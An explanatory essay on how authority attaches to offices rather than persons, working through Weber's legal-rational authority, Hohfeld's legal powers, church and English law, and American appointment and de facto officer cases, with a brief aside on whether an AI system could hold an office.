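# Bureaucratic authority vested in offices rather than persons

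## What does it mean for authority to belong to an office?

Bureaucratic authority comes with a position in an organisation and passes to whoever holds the position next. A tax inspector has it, and so does a company's head of personnel. People comply with the inspector's demand because the rules entitle an inspector to make it, and they would comply with her successor on the same terms. The classic account comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who regarded the arrangement as a historical exception. He wrote in *Bureaucracy* (1921) that rulers in the Mongol empire and the empires of the ancient Orient carried out their most important measures through trustees, companions and court servants, and gave them loosely defined commissions for each case.

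An office is a lasting position whose duties and powers are set by rules. It continues to exist when its holder changes, and even while it is vacant. Suppose a town requires late-night cafés to have a permit, and its by-law demands two fire exits. On Monday the licensing officer refuses an application because the premises have only one, and on Tuesday she retires. On Wednesday the refusal still stands, although she no longer holds the office.

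### Power and authority

Weber defines power and authority in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the English title of part of *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published. Power (*Macht*) is the chance that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will, even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. Authority (*Herrschaft*) is the chance that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Translators have also translated *Herrschaft* as "imperative control", "domination", "rule" and "rulership". According to Anter's *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, Weber used "chance" to mean something close to probability, so a person can have more or less power or authority.

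In the German text of *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (1921), Weber defines power in terms of "one's own will" (*den eignen Willen*), but authority only in terms of "a command" (*Befehl*). Suppose the licensing officer eats every week at the applicant's other café and wants the second one to open, but refuses the permit because the by-law leaves her no choice. She has not carried out her own will in any ordinary sense. Yet the clerk records the refusal and the applicant does not open the café, which is all that Weber's definition of authority requires. Anter concludes that rulership "has nothing to do with the enforcement of one's own will".

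That is probably a little too strong. Anter also reports that Weber called authority a "special case of power", which ought to involve somebody's will, if not the officer's then perhaps that of the councillors who passed the by-law. But the phrase comes from early drafts, where Anter points out that Weber used the terms loosely, often writing *Herrschaft* for what he later called *Macht*. Even with his later definition, Weber added that authority depends on the actual presence of someone who successfully gives orders to others. The English translation has "one person" here, where the German has only a participle meaning "one who commands". The difference matters little, since Weber was almost certainly thinking of people.

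Power is a much broader idea than authority. Weber called it "sociologically amorphous" because any personal quality or combination of circumstances may put someone in a position to get their way. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller banks has power over them. It has authority over them only if its management gives them orders, can expect them to obey simply because these are orders, and checks that they do.

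Obedience also has a narrow meaning. Someone who obeys acts as if the content of the command were reason enough in itself, because he has a formal duty to obey, whatever he thinks of its merits. The clerk who registers the refusal obeys even if he thinks the two-exit rule is absurd. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber named fear, hope and interests of every sort among people's real motives for obeying, and elsewhere he allowed that people fake loyalty or submit because they have no alternative. But he thought that custom and self-interest alone were an unreliable basis for authority, and that a durable system normally also needs people to believe in its legitimacy.

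### Three grounds for obeying

Weber sorted systems of authority by the kind of legitimacy that rulers claim. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief because custom gives him his position, and they owe him personal loyalty. Under charismatic authority, they obey a prophet, war hero or other leader whom they believe to have exceptional gifts, and the authority tends to fade if the gifts stop producing results. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance for droughts and floods. Under legal-rational authority, people accept a command because whoever issued it had the right to do so under valid rules.

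People obey a chief or a prophet as a person, but they do not obey a licensing officer that way. Weber explained why in the chapter on types of authority in the same book, where he argued that legal authority rests on several connected beliefs. People can deliberately make rules, by agreement or by imposition, and claim obedience to them. The rules form a consistent system of abstract norms, which administrators apply to cases. Whoever gives commands holds an office and must follow the same impersonal order when giving them. Those who obey do so as members of the body concerned, whether as citizens or as members of a church or association, and what they obey is "the law".

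People have to obey a superior only in matters that her office covers. If the licensing officer told the applicant to repaint his house, he could ignore her, because no rule gives her authority over that. Weber found the same limit in the Catholic doctrine of papal infallibility, which covers what a pope pronounces *ex cathedra*, in the exercise of his office, but not his private affairs. The rules also bind those at the top. Weber explicitly included the elected president of a state, who may issue only the commands that the rules provide for, just as a clerk may.

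### How the rules tie power to the position

Weber listed the features of bureaucratic office several times, changing which ones he included and their order. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, treat the result as a checklist and doubt that it is complete or coherent. The list is more coherent if we read each feature as something the office-holder may not do.

Every office has a fixed jurisdiction. The rules assign it certain duties, the powers of command that go with them, and specific means of compulsion with conditions for their use. The licensing officer therefore cannot settle the applicant's tax bill or invent a penalty for a café that opens without a permit. She also has to work by general rules. Weber noted that when the law lets an agency regulate a matter by decree, the theory of modern administration takes this as permission to make general rules about it, not to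 issue separate commands for each case. That stops her from granting privileges and personal favours, which Weber regarded as the normal way for a lord to govern under patrimonial rule.

Offices form a hierarchy in which higher ones supervise lower ones and the people affected can appeal upwards, so an officer's decision may not be final. Hierarchy also limits her superior, since a higher office may not simply take over the business of a lower one. In the same discussion, Weber describes the office as outlasting the person who holds it. In the 1968 translation of his *Bureaucracy*, he remarks that once an office exists, a vacancy always leads to a new appointment. The remark is weaker and odder in an older English version, where an office which has fulfilled its task "tends to continue in existence and be held by another incumbent".

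Officials put their decisions, proposals and rules in writing, even when they discuss them aloud first. Written files stop an officer from later denying a decision or supplying better reasons for it. They also stop her from taking the only record with her when she leaves.

A superior appoints the official for her training, which an examination or diploma has usually confirmed. She cannot claim the post by birth or pass it on to her daughter. Weber also excluded elected officials from his pure type of bureaucracy, because a subordinate who owes her position to voters or party bosses does not depend on her superior's judgment and may stand against him.

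The official receives a fixed salary in money, graded mainly by rank and usually followed by a pension. She may not make her living from what applicants pay. Under older arrangements, an official owed the ruler a set sum and kept whatever he could collect above it, so he ran the office as a business and charged for every permit.

Finally, she owns neither the post nor the equipment. The building, the money and the files belong to the organisation, she has to account for her use of them, and she does official work away from her home. She cannot sell the post, lease it or pledge its income, as people once did. The sale of offices was a regular institution in the Papal State, France and England. In England it included officers' commissions and lasted well into the nineteenth century. Weber held that legal protection against dismissal is meant to let officials carry out their duties impersonally,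 not to give them ownership of their posts. He also saw that officials have their own reasons to blur the distinction between holding a post and owning it. In a passage reprinted in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, he described bureaucracies as striving for a "right to the office" that would end arbitrary treatment by superiors.

In return for this security, Weber argued, a modern official accepts a duty of loyalty to the purpose of the office, whereas a vassal is loyal to his lord and a disciple to his master. The mayor therefore cannot demand that the licensing officer run his errands. Weber applied all of this to private firms as much as to the state.

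Weber made one large exception. He thought the head of a bureaucracy is never a purely bureaucratic figure. Ministers and presidents need no technical qualifications, and an entrepreneur holds his position much as a monarch holds a throne. The authority of all these heads still consists in a sphere of legal competence, though Weber had doubts about how far they could control trained officials. His favourite story about replaceability concerns one such head, Bismarck, who had spent years making his ministers completely dependent on him. When Bismarck resigned, he was surprised to see them go on administering their offices undismayed, as if someone had merely exchanged one figure in the machine for another. The story is thin evidence because it shows that the work went on, but not whether the ministers made the same decisions as before.

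### A deliberately pure model

No actual licensing department looks quite like this, and Weber did not expect one to. Legal-rational bureaucracy is an ideal type, a model that a researcher builds by exaggerating certain features of real cases and combining them into one consistent picture. The researcher then compares a real organisation with the model and studies the differences. In a passage quoted by Sager and Rosser, Weber called such a model "a utopia", meaning that it exists nowhere in reality. "Ideal" does not imply approval. Sager and Rosser complain that later writers have repeatedly mistaken the model for a description of bureaucracy, or for advice on how to design one.

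Weber expected real cases to be mixtures. A president elected by plebiscite may have both a defined legal competence and a devoted personal following, and his officials may obey him for both reasons. So when an officer gives permits to her friends, her conduct shows how far her department is from the ideal type but does not refute it. Because Weber built the separation of post and person into the model, it cannot be evidence that power in real organisations stays with the post when the holder changes; that has to be established by observation.

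### Legal power and social power

Weber's definitions concern what people in fact do. Lawyers use "power" in a different sense, and the standard analysis is by the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919), Hohfeld explained that a person's legal position can change through facts that no human being controls or through facts under someone's "volitional control". In the second case, whoever has the paramount control has the legal power to make the change. Someone else has the corresponding liability, which means only that their legal position can be changed.

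In these terms, the applicant starts the week with a duty not to open his café. A permit would replace that duty with what Hohfeld called a privilege, the absence of a duty. The officer has the power to make that change, and the applicant is under a liability to it, even though he would welcome it. The applicant also has a power. Hohfeld observed that a traveller who applies properly to an innkeeper and offers sufficient payment imposes on him a duty to provide a room. Similarly, an applicant who hands in a complete form presumably imposes on the licensing officer a duty to decide.

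Having a legal power is different from being free to use it. If a landowner promises one neighbour never to sell to another and then does so, she breaks her promise, but the sale still takes effect. Hohfeld also distinguished legal power from the physical ability to perform the acts needed to exercise it, such as signing a form. He compared public officers to agents. A sheriff who sells a debtor's goods under a court's writ can change the debtor's title to them, much as an agent can change the title of the principal who appointed him. This account relies on a definition of legal power that refers to human volition. Hohfeld presented the definition as approximate but sufficient for practical purposes, and did not discuss non-human holders of legal power.

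Social power is the ability to affect what people in fact do or what happens to them, and it can exist without legal power. A restaurant critic can drive away a café's customers without changing anyone's rights. Legal power can also take effect where social power is weak. If the applicant opens on Monday night without a permit and nobody stops him, the officer has used her legal power effectively, because he is now in breach of a duty, but her social power over him seems slight. Authority in Weber's sense, like social power, depends on what people in fact do. If everyone ignored the town's permits, the officer would have no authority, even though she would keep her legal power for as long as the by-law stood.

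### Monday's decision and Tuesday's retirement

In everyday speech, "office" overlaps with words such as "role" and "job". A role is the pattern of behaviour that others expect of someone, and it may have no rules or powers behind it. The licensing officer may have been the one who calmed angry applicants down, but nobody has to take that over when she leaves. A job is a particular person's paid work for an employer, so the officer's job ends when she retires on Tuesday, while her office continues. The licensing department's cleaner has a job but no office in the sense used here, and an unpaid lay judge holds an office without having a job in that capacity. Weber also distinguished office from employment when he denied that taking up an office is an ordinary exchange of services for pay.

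If the town keeps to the pure type, the parts of her working life separate as follows.

| On Monday | On Wednesday |
| --- | --- |
| The refusal | Still in force; the applicant still has a duty not to open |
| The legal power to grant or refuse permits | With the post, whether or not the town has found a successor |
| The application, the plans and her written reasons | In the file |
| Desk, stamp and passwords | With the department, which owned them all along |
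| The salary | With the post |
| The pension she has earned | With her |
| Her training and certificates | With her; the successor must bring his own |
| What she knew and never wrote down | With her |
| Her standing with builders, colleagues and the mayor | Mostly with her |

If she changed her mind on Wednesday and signed a permit at her kitchen table, the paper would have no legal effect. A call to her former clerk might have some effect in practice, but that would be social power belonging to her personally.

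Her judgment is harder to assign to the office or to her. The by-law in this case required two exits and there was one, so any competent officer would have refused. If it had required only "adequate" exits, she would have had discretion, the room for choice that rules leave to an officeholder, and she would have been the one interpreting "adequate" to mean two. Her successor, with the same legal power, might accept one wide door, which would make the applicant's prospects much better. Some of her judgment may remain in written guidance or in the habits of a clerk she trained. Weber wrote that officials gain special knowledge of facts through the conduct of office and also have a store of documents to draw on. A retiring official leaves the documents but takes much of the knowledge with her, and this loss matters more when the organisation depends more on experts.

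People who accept this account can still disagree about what an office is. On one reading, it is a precedent for giving authority to AI systems. People in modern states and firms have long obeyed commands whose force came from a position and a set of rules, regardless of who held the position. If it doesn't matter which person holds an office, it may not matter whether the holder is a person. An AI system could then fill the licensing officer's post and have its powers, just as her successor does.

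On the other reading, "office" is a convenient word for an arrangement among people. Councillors passed the by-law, a woman read the plans and signed the refusal, a clerk registered it, and the applicant kept his premises closed because he expected the police to come if he opened. Weber himself explained social life through the actions of individuals. When the officer retires, another person takes her place, so the chain still consists entirely of people. Replacing her with an AI system would be something new, and the long record of people succeeding one another in office would not show whose power it was exercising.

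## How does the law keep an office apart from the person who holds it?

Both readings assume that the licensing officer's refusal remains in force after she retires, a principle that lawyers had to establish. Over some fifteen centuries, they worked out, one problem at a time, what should happen when an official turns out to be wicked, dies in the middle of a case, takes office as a child, or was never validly appointed. Many of the oldest answers come from the Christian church.

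### Wicked priests and dead abbots

In 303 the Roman emperor Diocletian ordered Christians to surrender their scriptures for burning, and some clergy complied. Within a decade, a large party of North African Christians rejected a new bishop of Carthage because, they alleged, one of the bishops who consecrated him had handed over the books. These Christians, known as Donatists after their leader Donatus, held that a cleric who betrayed the faith lost the Holy Spirit and could not give it to others. They therefore considered his baptisms and ordinations void, and they rebaptised converts from the rival church.

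Augustine, the bishop of Hippo, argued around 400 that baptism belongs to Christ and the priest only administers it, so a baptism by Judas would be worth as much as one by Peter. He also argued that priests can hide their sins, so nobody could be sure of having been baptised if validity depended on the priest's conscience. The same reasoning applies to permits. If a licensing officer's private vices invalidated her decisions, no café owner could rely on his permit without first investigating her.

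Augustine separated a priest's powers from his merits, but he did not quite attach them to an office. In Catholic doctrine, ordination marks a man permanently. A priest's bishop can forbid him to celebrate mass, and he sins if he disobeys, but the mass is still valid. Medieval canon lawyers, who specialised in church law, distinguished this power, the power of order, from jurisdiction, the power to judge disputes and discipline clergy. A bishop who lost his diocese lost his jurisdiction over it. The officer's power over permits is like jurisdiction, so her signature at the kitchen table has no legal effect.

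The priesthood was also Weber's main example of "charisma of office". In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he described how followers who have lost a gifted leader may come to believe that a ritual, such as anointing or the laying on of hands, can pass the gift on. They then trust the rite and the position, whatever they think of the man. Weber counted the Donatists among the movements that resisted this, along with the Quakers, who despised the "hireling" preacher. Because his account concerns belief, it may help explain why congregations went on obeying mediocre bishops, but it does not settle which of a bishop's acts were valid.

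Medieval popes received far more disputes than they could hear, so they commissioned local clergy to judge cases for them. Sometimes a judge died before finishing a case, and the church needed a rule for whether his successor could take over. Pope Alexander III (1159–1181) gave one in *Quoniam abbas*, a decretal (a papal letter that settles a point of law). If the pope had addressed the commission to the abbot of a certain monastery without naming him, the next abbot could continue the case, but a commission addressed to a named man ended when he died.

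The rule is easy to apply because it depends only on how the letter is addressed. It is also a reasonable guess about the pope's intentions, since a pope who writes a personal name has probably chosen the man for his own skill or honesty, which his successor may lack. Around 1215 the canonist Damasus expressed the rule in the maxim that the dignity never perishes, although individuals die every day. Later lawyers applied the same reasoning to whoever grants a favour. A favour granted "at our pleasure" ended when the pope who granted it died, while one granted at the pleasure of the Apostolic See, the papal office itself, continued until a later pope revoked it.

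The church also restricted how a man could come into an office. *Toward a Theory of Office* (Carpenter, 2025) describes how King Philip I of France imprisoned Ivo, bishop of Chartres, in 1092. Ivo had refused to attend Philip's wedding because the king already had a wife. When Ivo heard that his supporters planned to free him by force, he rebuked them, writing that a man who recovered a bishopric by arms would be acting as an invader. He took the same view of people who bought church offices, a practice known as simony. In his view, a man who bought a bishopric might pass for a bishop among people who knew no better, but he was not one. Pope Gregory the Great had written in 599 that a buyer "seeks not the office but the title".

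Together, Augustine's and Ivo's views imply that a properly appointed scoundrel has the powers of a bishop, while a decent man who bought his appointment does not. Peter Damian, an eleventh-century cardinal and also a reformer, did not go as far as Ivo. He defended ordinations by bishops who had bought their posts, partly because such men had ordained so many priests. American courts face much the same difficulty when they find an official's appointment invalid.

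### A loan, a second body and a corporation of one

The French jurist Jean Bodin wrote in 1576 that an office is "a thing borrowed". He had in mind the Roman contract of *commodatum*, the free loan of a particular object for an agreed use. The borrower never becomes the owner, so he cannot sell the object or leave it to his children, and he has to give it back. But the loan also protects the officeholder, because the lender cannot take the office back until the agreed time is up. Bodin contrasted an office with a commission for a special task, which he compared to something held on sufferance that the owner may reclaim at any time.

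If officials borrow their offices, someone else must own them. According to Carpenter, Bodin held that offices belong to the sovereign, whoever that is, so an officeholder is never the sovereign. Bodin was saying what offices ought to be, since the French crown was selling them at the time.

The loan analogy fails for a king, who has nobody to borrow from, and English lawyers instead said that he had two bodies. Edward VI came to the throne at nine and leased out royal land before he was of age. An ordinary child could later have got out of such a lease. In 1561, eight years after Edward's death, lawyers decided that his lease still held because the king has two bodies. *The King's Two Bodies* (Kantorowicz, 1957) follows this idea through Edmund Plowden's law reports. The king's natural body can be a child's, fall ill and die. His "body politic" consists of government and has no age or illness,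 so nothing wrong with the natural body can undo what he does as king. Plowden's reports also explain that English lawyers spoke of a king's "demise" instead of his death because the word meant that the body politic had moved to another natural body.

The theory of the king's two bodies joins the office to the man while he lives and separates them only when he dies. According to Plowden's reports, the king does not have a natural body distinct from the royal office. The two make up one person, and even land he acquired in his private capacity takes on some of the qualities of Crown property. Royal lawyers used the idea to enlarge the king's powers, but in 1642 Parliament turned it against Charles I by claiming the king's own authority to raise troops to fight him.

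Clerics probably used such devices first. Baldissone (2024), in *The Pope's Two Bodies*, argues that Kantorowicz underplayed the church's part, although Kantorowicz did find a precedent for the king's two bodies in medieval writing about the two bodies of Christ. An anonymous Norman author of around 1100 described the pope as "having many persons". In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV wrote that lawyers could treat a group as one person, and Baldissone considers this probably the earliest forerunner of the artificial legal person.

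English lawyers extended the idea of a corporation to offices with a single holder. An ordinary corporation, such as a college, has many members and continues as they come and go. A "corporation sole", such as the parson of a parish, a bishop or the monarch, has one member at a time. The parson holds the church's land in this capacity, and the next parson gets it without anyone having to transfer it.

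The legal historian F. W. Maitland thought the corporation sole, which was meant to make an office a lasting legal person, was a failure. In his 1900 essay *The Corporation Sole*, he pointed out that when a parson died, the freehold of the church land was "in abeyance", owned by nobody, until a new parson arrived. If the office were a lasting legal person, it would have owned the land in the meantime. Movable goods usually went to the dead man's executors rather than the next parson. By contrast, the law had joined the king to his office so thoroughly that Parliament had to pass an act in 1800 to make clear that he could own land privately.

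Maitland's examples are good evidence against taking the second body literally. Land, movable goods and leases each followed their own rule, and calling the office a person did not determine what happened to any of them.

### What makes a position an office in American law

In the United States, how a position must be filled depends on whether it is an office. The Appointments Clause of the Constitution requires the president to appoint "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent. Congress may instead let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint "inferior" officers. Ordinary employees can be hired in other ways, so judges have to distinguish officers from employees.

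In *United States v. Maurice* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall treated an office as separate from the person who holds it. The government was suing to recover money from an "agent of fortifications" whom the secretary of war had appointed. Marshall asked whether the agent's work was a continuing duty set by the government. "[I]f those duties continue, though the person be changed", he wrote, it is very difficult to distinguish the position from an office. He concluded that the position was an office and that the secretary had no authority to fill it, but that the government could still recover its money.

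In *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch, relied partly on Marshall's reasoning. They concluded that a federal office has two essential features. The law delegates some of the government's sovereign power to the position, which mostly means power to bind the government or other people, and the position is "continuing". They pointed out that the Constitution provides for filling vacancies, which makes sense only if an office can exist without a holder.

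The same lawyers denied that an officer needs discretion. Many early customs inspectors and court clerks were officers even though they had hardly any choice about what to do. A revenue officer's classification of someone's goods was binding unless a superior changed it on appeal. By this standard, a licensing officer who must refuse any café with one exit holds an office as fully as one who decides for herself whether the exits are "adequate".

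In *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the Supreme Court considered whether administrative law judges appointed by the federal securities regulator's staff to hear its cases were officers. The Court held that an officer occupies a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority", and that these judges did both. They had career appointments to a position whose duties, salary and means of appointment were set by statute, and they ran hearings much as a trial judge does. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) adopted the Court's wording and added that the position must be part of the federal government.

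Temporary positions are harder to classify. The 2025 opinion kept three guidelines for them: whether the duties would continue under a different person, how long the position is likely to last, and whether its duties are more than "incidental". The last is mainly meant to prevent evasion. Without it, Congress could let the post of attorney general expire and renew it every year, then claim that it was never an office. The Office of Legal Counsel would also consider whether the same duties have passed from one position to another "in a largely unbroken chain across time".

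The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, a guide for Congress updated in May 2026, describes how courts have classified various positions.

| Position | Office? | What the court noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeon who examined pensioners when asked (1879) | No | Occasional work, no regular budget for his pay |
| Merchant who revalued one disputed shipment (1890) | No | Chosen for the particular case |
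| Independent counsel investigating one matter (1988) | Yes | The post would end with the task, but the Court still thought it "clear" |
| Securities regulator's administrative law judge (2018) | Yes | Permanent post with duties fixed by statute |
| Special prosecutors appointed by a court (2022) | Yes | Not personal, fleeting or incidental |

It is not obvious why the independent counsel, who conducted a single investigation, held an office when the merchant, who made a single valuation, did not. The Office of Legal Counsel conceded in 2007 that no definition would fit all the precedents, but Marshall's question gives the right answer in most of them. The tests assume that an individual will fill the position, so they do not settle whether an AI system could.

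American law also distinguishes holding an office from doing its work. In *United States v. Eaton* (1898), the Supreme Court held that a vice consul did not become the consul by temporarily performing the consul's duties. A federal appeals court later upheld a former chief of staff's service as acting attorney general without Senate confirmation for that post. If the town asks a clerk to sign permits until it finds a new licensing officer, the permits may be valid even though the office is vacant.

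### Suing an office

A lawsuit against an official can continue after she leaves office. Suppose the café owner sues the licensing officer in an American federal court to make her reconsider, and she retires before the hearing. If he sued her in her official capacity, her successor automatically becomes the defendant under Rule 25(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The successor doesn't have to be accused of anything to be bound by the court's order. The Supreme Court explained in *Kentucky v. Graham* (1985) that such a suit is really against the government body, which pays any money the plaintiff wins.

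He could also sue her personally, for example for damages because she had violated his constitutional rights. That claim would continue against her after she retired, and her successor would owe nothing. She would have to pay any damages herself unless she had a defence such as immunity or the town had agreed to cover her. The same act can lead to both kinds of suit.

Automatic substitution dates only from a 1961 rule change. Before then, a lawsuit could lapse because the official being sued had left office. In *Snyder v. Buck* (1950), a naval officer's widow had sued the paymaster general of the navy for a death benefit. He retired, and no one substituted his successor within the six months that the law then allowed, so the Supreme Court held that her suit had lapsed. The navy and her claim still existed, but in procedural terms she had sued a man who no longer had the power to pay her.

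The law still does not always keep an office apart from the person who holds it. American states are generally immune from private suits in federal court, but since *Ex parte Young* (1908), a plaintiff can ask for an order to stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. In theory, the state could not have authorised the official to do this, so she is acting only as a person. Yet if she leaves office, her successor replaces her in the lawsuit, as though the suit had been against the office. These two ideas are hard to reconcile if taken literally, but courts accept both because plaintiffs need a way to stop unlawful government action.

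### When the appointment was invalid

Suppose the town discovers that the wrong committee appointed the licensing officer ten years ago. If she never properly held the office, every permit she signed is open to question. Under the de facto officer doctrine, a court can uphold the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office and did its work, even though the appointment was defective. The usual justification is that people who deal with officials cannot be expected to investigate how each one got the job, which is close to Augustine's practical argument against the Donatists.

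In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court found that members of Congress had appointed several members of the Federal Election Commission in a way the Constitution did not allow, but it still gave the commission's past acts "de facto validity". The Court has been less forgiving towards the government when someone objects promptly. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard had challenged the appointment of judges on a military appeals court while they were still considering his case. The Supreme Court refused to treat the judges' actions as valid under the de facto officer doctrine and gave him a new appeal.

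In *Lucia*, too, the plaintiff had objected in time, and the Court ordered a new hearing. It also required a different judge, even if the original one had received a valid appointment by then, because he could hardly consider the case as if he had never decided it. If only the office mattered, a valid appointment should have been enough, but the Court also took account of the person who held it.

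The de facto officer doctrine can make up for a defective appointment, but only if the office exists. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), a Tennessee law had created a board of county commissioners, which issued bonds to pay for railway stock. The state's courts held the law unconstitutional. Norton, a bondholder, argued that the commissioners had at least been de facto officers. The Supreme Court held that nobody can be an officer, even de facto, if there is no office to fill, so the bonds were worthless. This is probably the clearest legal evidence that an office is distinct from its holder, because the law treats a missing office differently from a defect in the holder's title.

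### More than a position

Carpenter thinks an office involves more than the rules so far, which concern who can act and whether the act counts. He starts from the idea that government by office puts power in "common nouns as opposed to proper nouns". In 1789, for instance, Congress created a "Secretary for the Department of War" and gave duties to whoever held that title. Today, federal drug law refers applications for new medicines to "the Secretary", meaning the secretary of health and human services. The secretary passed the power to approve them to the head of the Food and Drug Administration, who passed it on to career officials in 33 positions.

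An office is also a trust. Carpenter quotes Cicero's comparison of government to the work of a trustee, who must act for the benefit of the people in his care. The holder has to answer to others as well. Officials in ancient Greece went through public audits, and petitioners in medieval Europe expected a reply from any lord or bishop. In 1653 the English pamphleteer John Streater proposed that everyone who resigned an office should have to give a public account. Finally, others can remove a holder who fails in these duties. (How freely an American president may do so is a separate dispute.)

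On this view, an office is more than a job title or an informal role such as calming angry applicants. Because the licensing officer holds an office, everyone in town knows where to apply, whom to complain about and whose explanation to demand. To hold her office, someone would therefore have to answer for the permits they signed, as well as have the legal power to sign them.

This account seems right about what people have wanted from offices, but it is less certain that every office has these features. The 1789 act required everyone in the War Department to swear an oath. The act that created the Treasury that year did not require one, though it banned the department's officers from trade and from buying public land. Much of the older evidence consists of complaints, and Ivo would not have written so often about buyers of bishoprics if they had been rare. Carpenter calls the coherence of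 the old doctrine "questionable" and offers his theory as an agenda for research.

### Practical authority

A court can establish that the legal power to grant permits belongs to the licensing officer's post without finding out who decides which cafés may open, since the mayor may be telling her what to sign. Similarly, under American law, the president may give advisers "substantial practical authority" to develop policy and coordinate it among federal agencies, according to the Office of Legal Counsel. In its view, these advisers hold no office as long as they have no legal power over the agencies. Such an adviser could have far more social power than the officials who sign the resulting orders.

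The law is less clear when someone without an office appears to be giving the orders. Plaintiffs have alleged that Elon Musk did this in his work with the Department of Government Efficiency, and the Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that the question was still in litigation. On one reading of *Lucia*, their Appointments Clause claim must fail because a person with no established position cannot be an officer. That reading would give the government a reason not to create offices for its most powerful people. In 2012 a federal appeals court called a similar result "anomalous", and Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that using such power outside an office established by law is itself unconstitutional.

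The terms of an office can affect what its holders do. Carpenter cites Nicholas Parrillo's finding that federal prosecutors in the United States brought fewer cases once they received a fixed salary instead of a fee for each prosecution. This is good evidence that pay matters, but it does not show whether two prosecutors on the same salary would behave alike.

In *Spomer v. Littleton* (1974), Black residents of Cairo, Illinois, sued the local prosecutor for racial discrimination. He left office during the case, and his successor, Spomer, replaced him as a party. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts because nobody had alleged that Spomer would do the same.

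## Is the power of an office anything more than the power of people?

Two prosecutors can hold the same office and act differently, so one might conclude that an office does nothing by itself and that its power is really the power of whoever occupies it. This view is reductive because it explains the power of offices entirely by the powers, beliefs and acts of individual people. Weber seems to have both accepted and rejected it.

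### Weber on both sides

Weber held that people under legal authority obey an impersonal order. Yet in the opening chapter of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* he insisted that meaningful action exists only as the behaviour of individuals. He thought sociologists should treat a state or a company as a pattern in what individuals do or might do. For their purposes there was "no such thing as a collective personality which 'acts'".

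Weber accepted that lawyers may find it convenient or even indispensable to treat a state or a company as if it were a person with rights and duties. Sociologists use the lawyers' word because everybody knows it, but he thought they should mean something else by it. Weber was also wary of the "organic" school of sociology, which explained what people do by how it helps the whole society survive, much as a physiologist explains the work of an organ. He considered this a useful way to begin, and probably as far as anyone could get for the time being in studying termites, with their workers and soldiers. But sociologists can also ask what each person understood herself to be doing, which they cannot ask about a cell.

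Weber's claims that people obey an impersonal order and that only people act can be reconciled, because the first describes what the clerk and the applicant believe. A historian can explain a pilgrimage by the pilgrims' faith in a relic without sharing that faith. Similarly, Weber could explain compliance by the applicant's belief in the office without believing that the office itself acts.

People orient their conduct to ideas like the state, and Weber thought these ideas had a powerful and often decisive influence. A modern state exists partly because people act on the belief that it exists, or that it should. He remarked that sociologists could, with great pedantry, replace all their collective nouns with newly coined words, but people would still have the ideas in their minds. So an office has some reality for Weber, as something people believe in and act on. It is less clear whose power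 the licensing officer is using when she refuses a permit.

### The reductive argument

A defender of the reductive view can argue that it is hers, in four steps:

1. Only agents can exercise power.
2. An office is not an agent.
3. Every official act is the act of some person or persons.
4. Therefore, the power of an office is the power of whoever holds it.

Weber's definition of power almost guarantees the first step, since only an agent has a will to carry out, and even authority in his sense needs someone to issue the command. The second step is hard to deny for a single post, since the post of licensing officer cannot read a plan or change its mind, though some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that a whole organisation can have beliefs and aims of its own. The third step seems true of Monday's refusal. When a committee refuses a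 permit by vote, its members have refused it together, even though no single member has.

These steps imply that a person has to exercise the office's power, but not that the power is hers, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A hotel porter can open any room by turning the master key, but her ability to do so depends on the key and the locks. When she hands the key to the night porter, she loses that ability and he gains it, however different he is from her.

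Vacancies are harder for a reductionist to explain. Between the officer's retirement and her successor's appointment, the by-law still attaches the legal power over permits to the post. If that power were simply the holder's, it would have vanished when she retired on Tuesday, and a new one would appear when the town filled the post. A reductionist might accept this and say that during the vacancy there is only the conditional fact that anyone the town properly appoints will be able to grant permits. But something has to make that conditional true. The retired officer has no further part in the matter, so the obvious candidates are other people.

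### Positions that exist because people accept them

The American philosopher John Searle gave the most influential account of how other people could do this. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he described "status functions", which a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A ten-dollar bill, for example, buys things only because people treat it as money, whereas a hammer drives nails whatever anyone thinks of it. Searle imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory, high enough to stop people from crossing. The wall crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the line still works as a boundary because members and outsiders accept it as one.

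Searle's general formula is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a particular woman counts as the licensing officer in this town, and that status gives her rights and duties she would not otherwise have. People can accept her status without approving of it, as when they go along with an official they loathe. Searle denied that "we intend" is just a sum of many cases of "I intend", but he also held that such attitudes exist only in the minds of individuals, not in a group mind.

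Kirk Ludwig, another American philosopher, takes the reduction further in *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action* (2025). He starts with sentences such as "They moved the bench". He argues that when the movers act together, each contributes to a single event, the bench's moving. They share an intention if each intends to contribute in line with a common plan. This analysis does not refer to any intention that belongs to the group itself.

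For Ludwig, an institution is a group of people who fill a system of interlocking "status roles", which different people can occupy in succession. He uses chess to explain why these roles depend on acceptance. The rules fix how a pawn moves but not what it is made of, so two people can play with bottle caps as long as they both treat each cap as the same piece. Similarly, a town's by-law describes what a licensing officer does, but people also need to accept the same person as the officer. Otherwise, an applicant might arrive with a permit from one claimant and find that another had refused it.

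Ludwig's account explains succession simply. An organisation continues as its members come and go, but whenever it acts, it does so through what its members do at that time, and he sees no need for a "super-agent" behind them. The philosopher Seumas Miller discussed this point in *Kirk Ludwig, "From Plural to Institutional Agency"*, a review of Ludwig's earlier book. On this view, what the United States Supreme Court does at any time is what its justices at that time do. "The Supreme Court" is a description, like "the President", and could have applied to different individuals. A sentence about what the licensing officer has done since 1970 would likewise be about a series of people.

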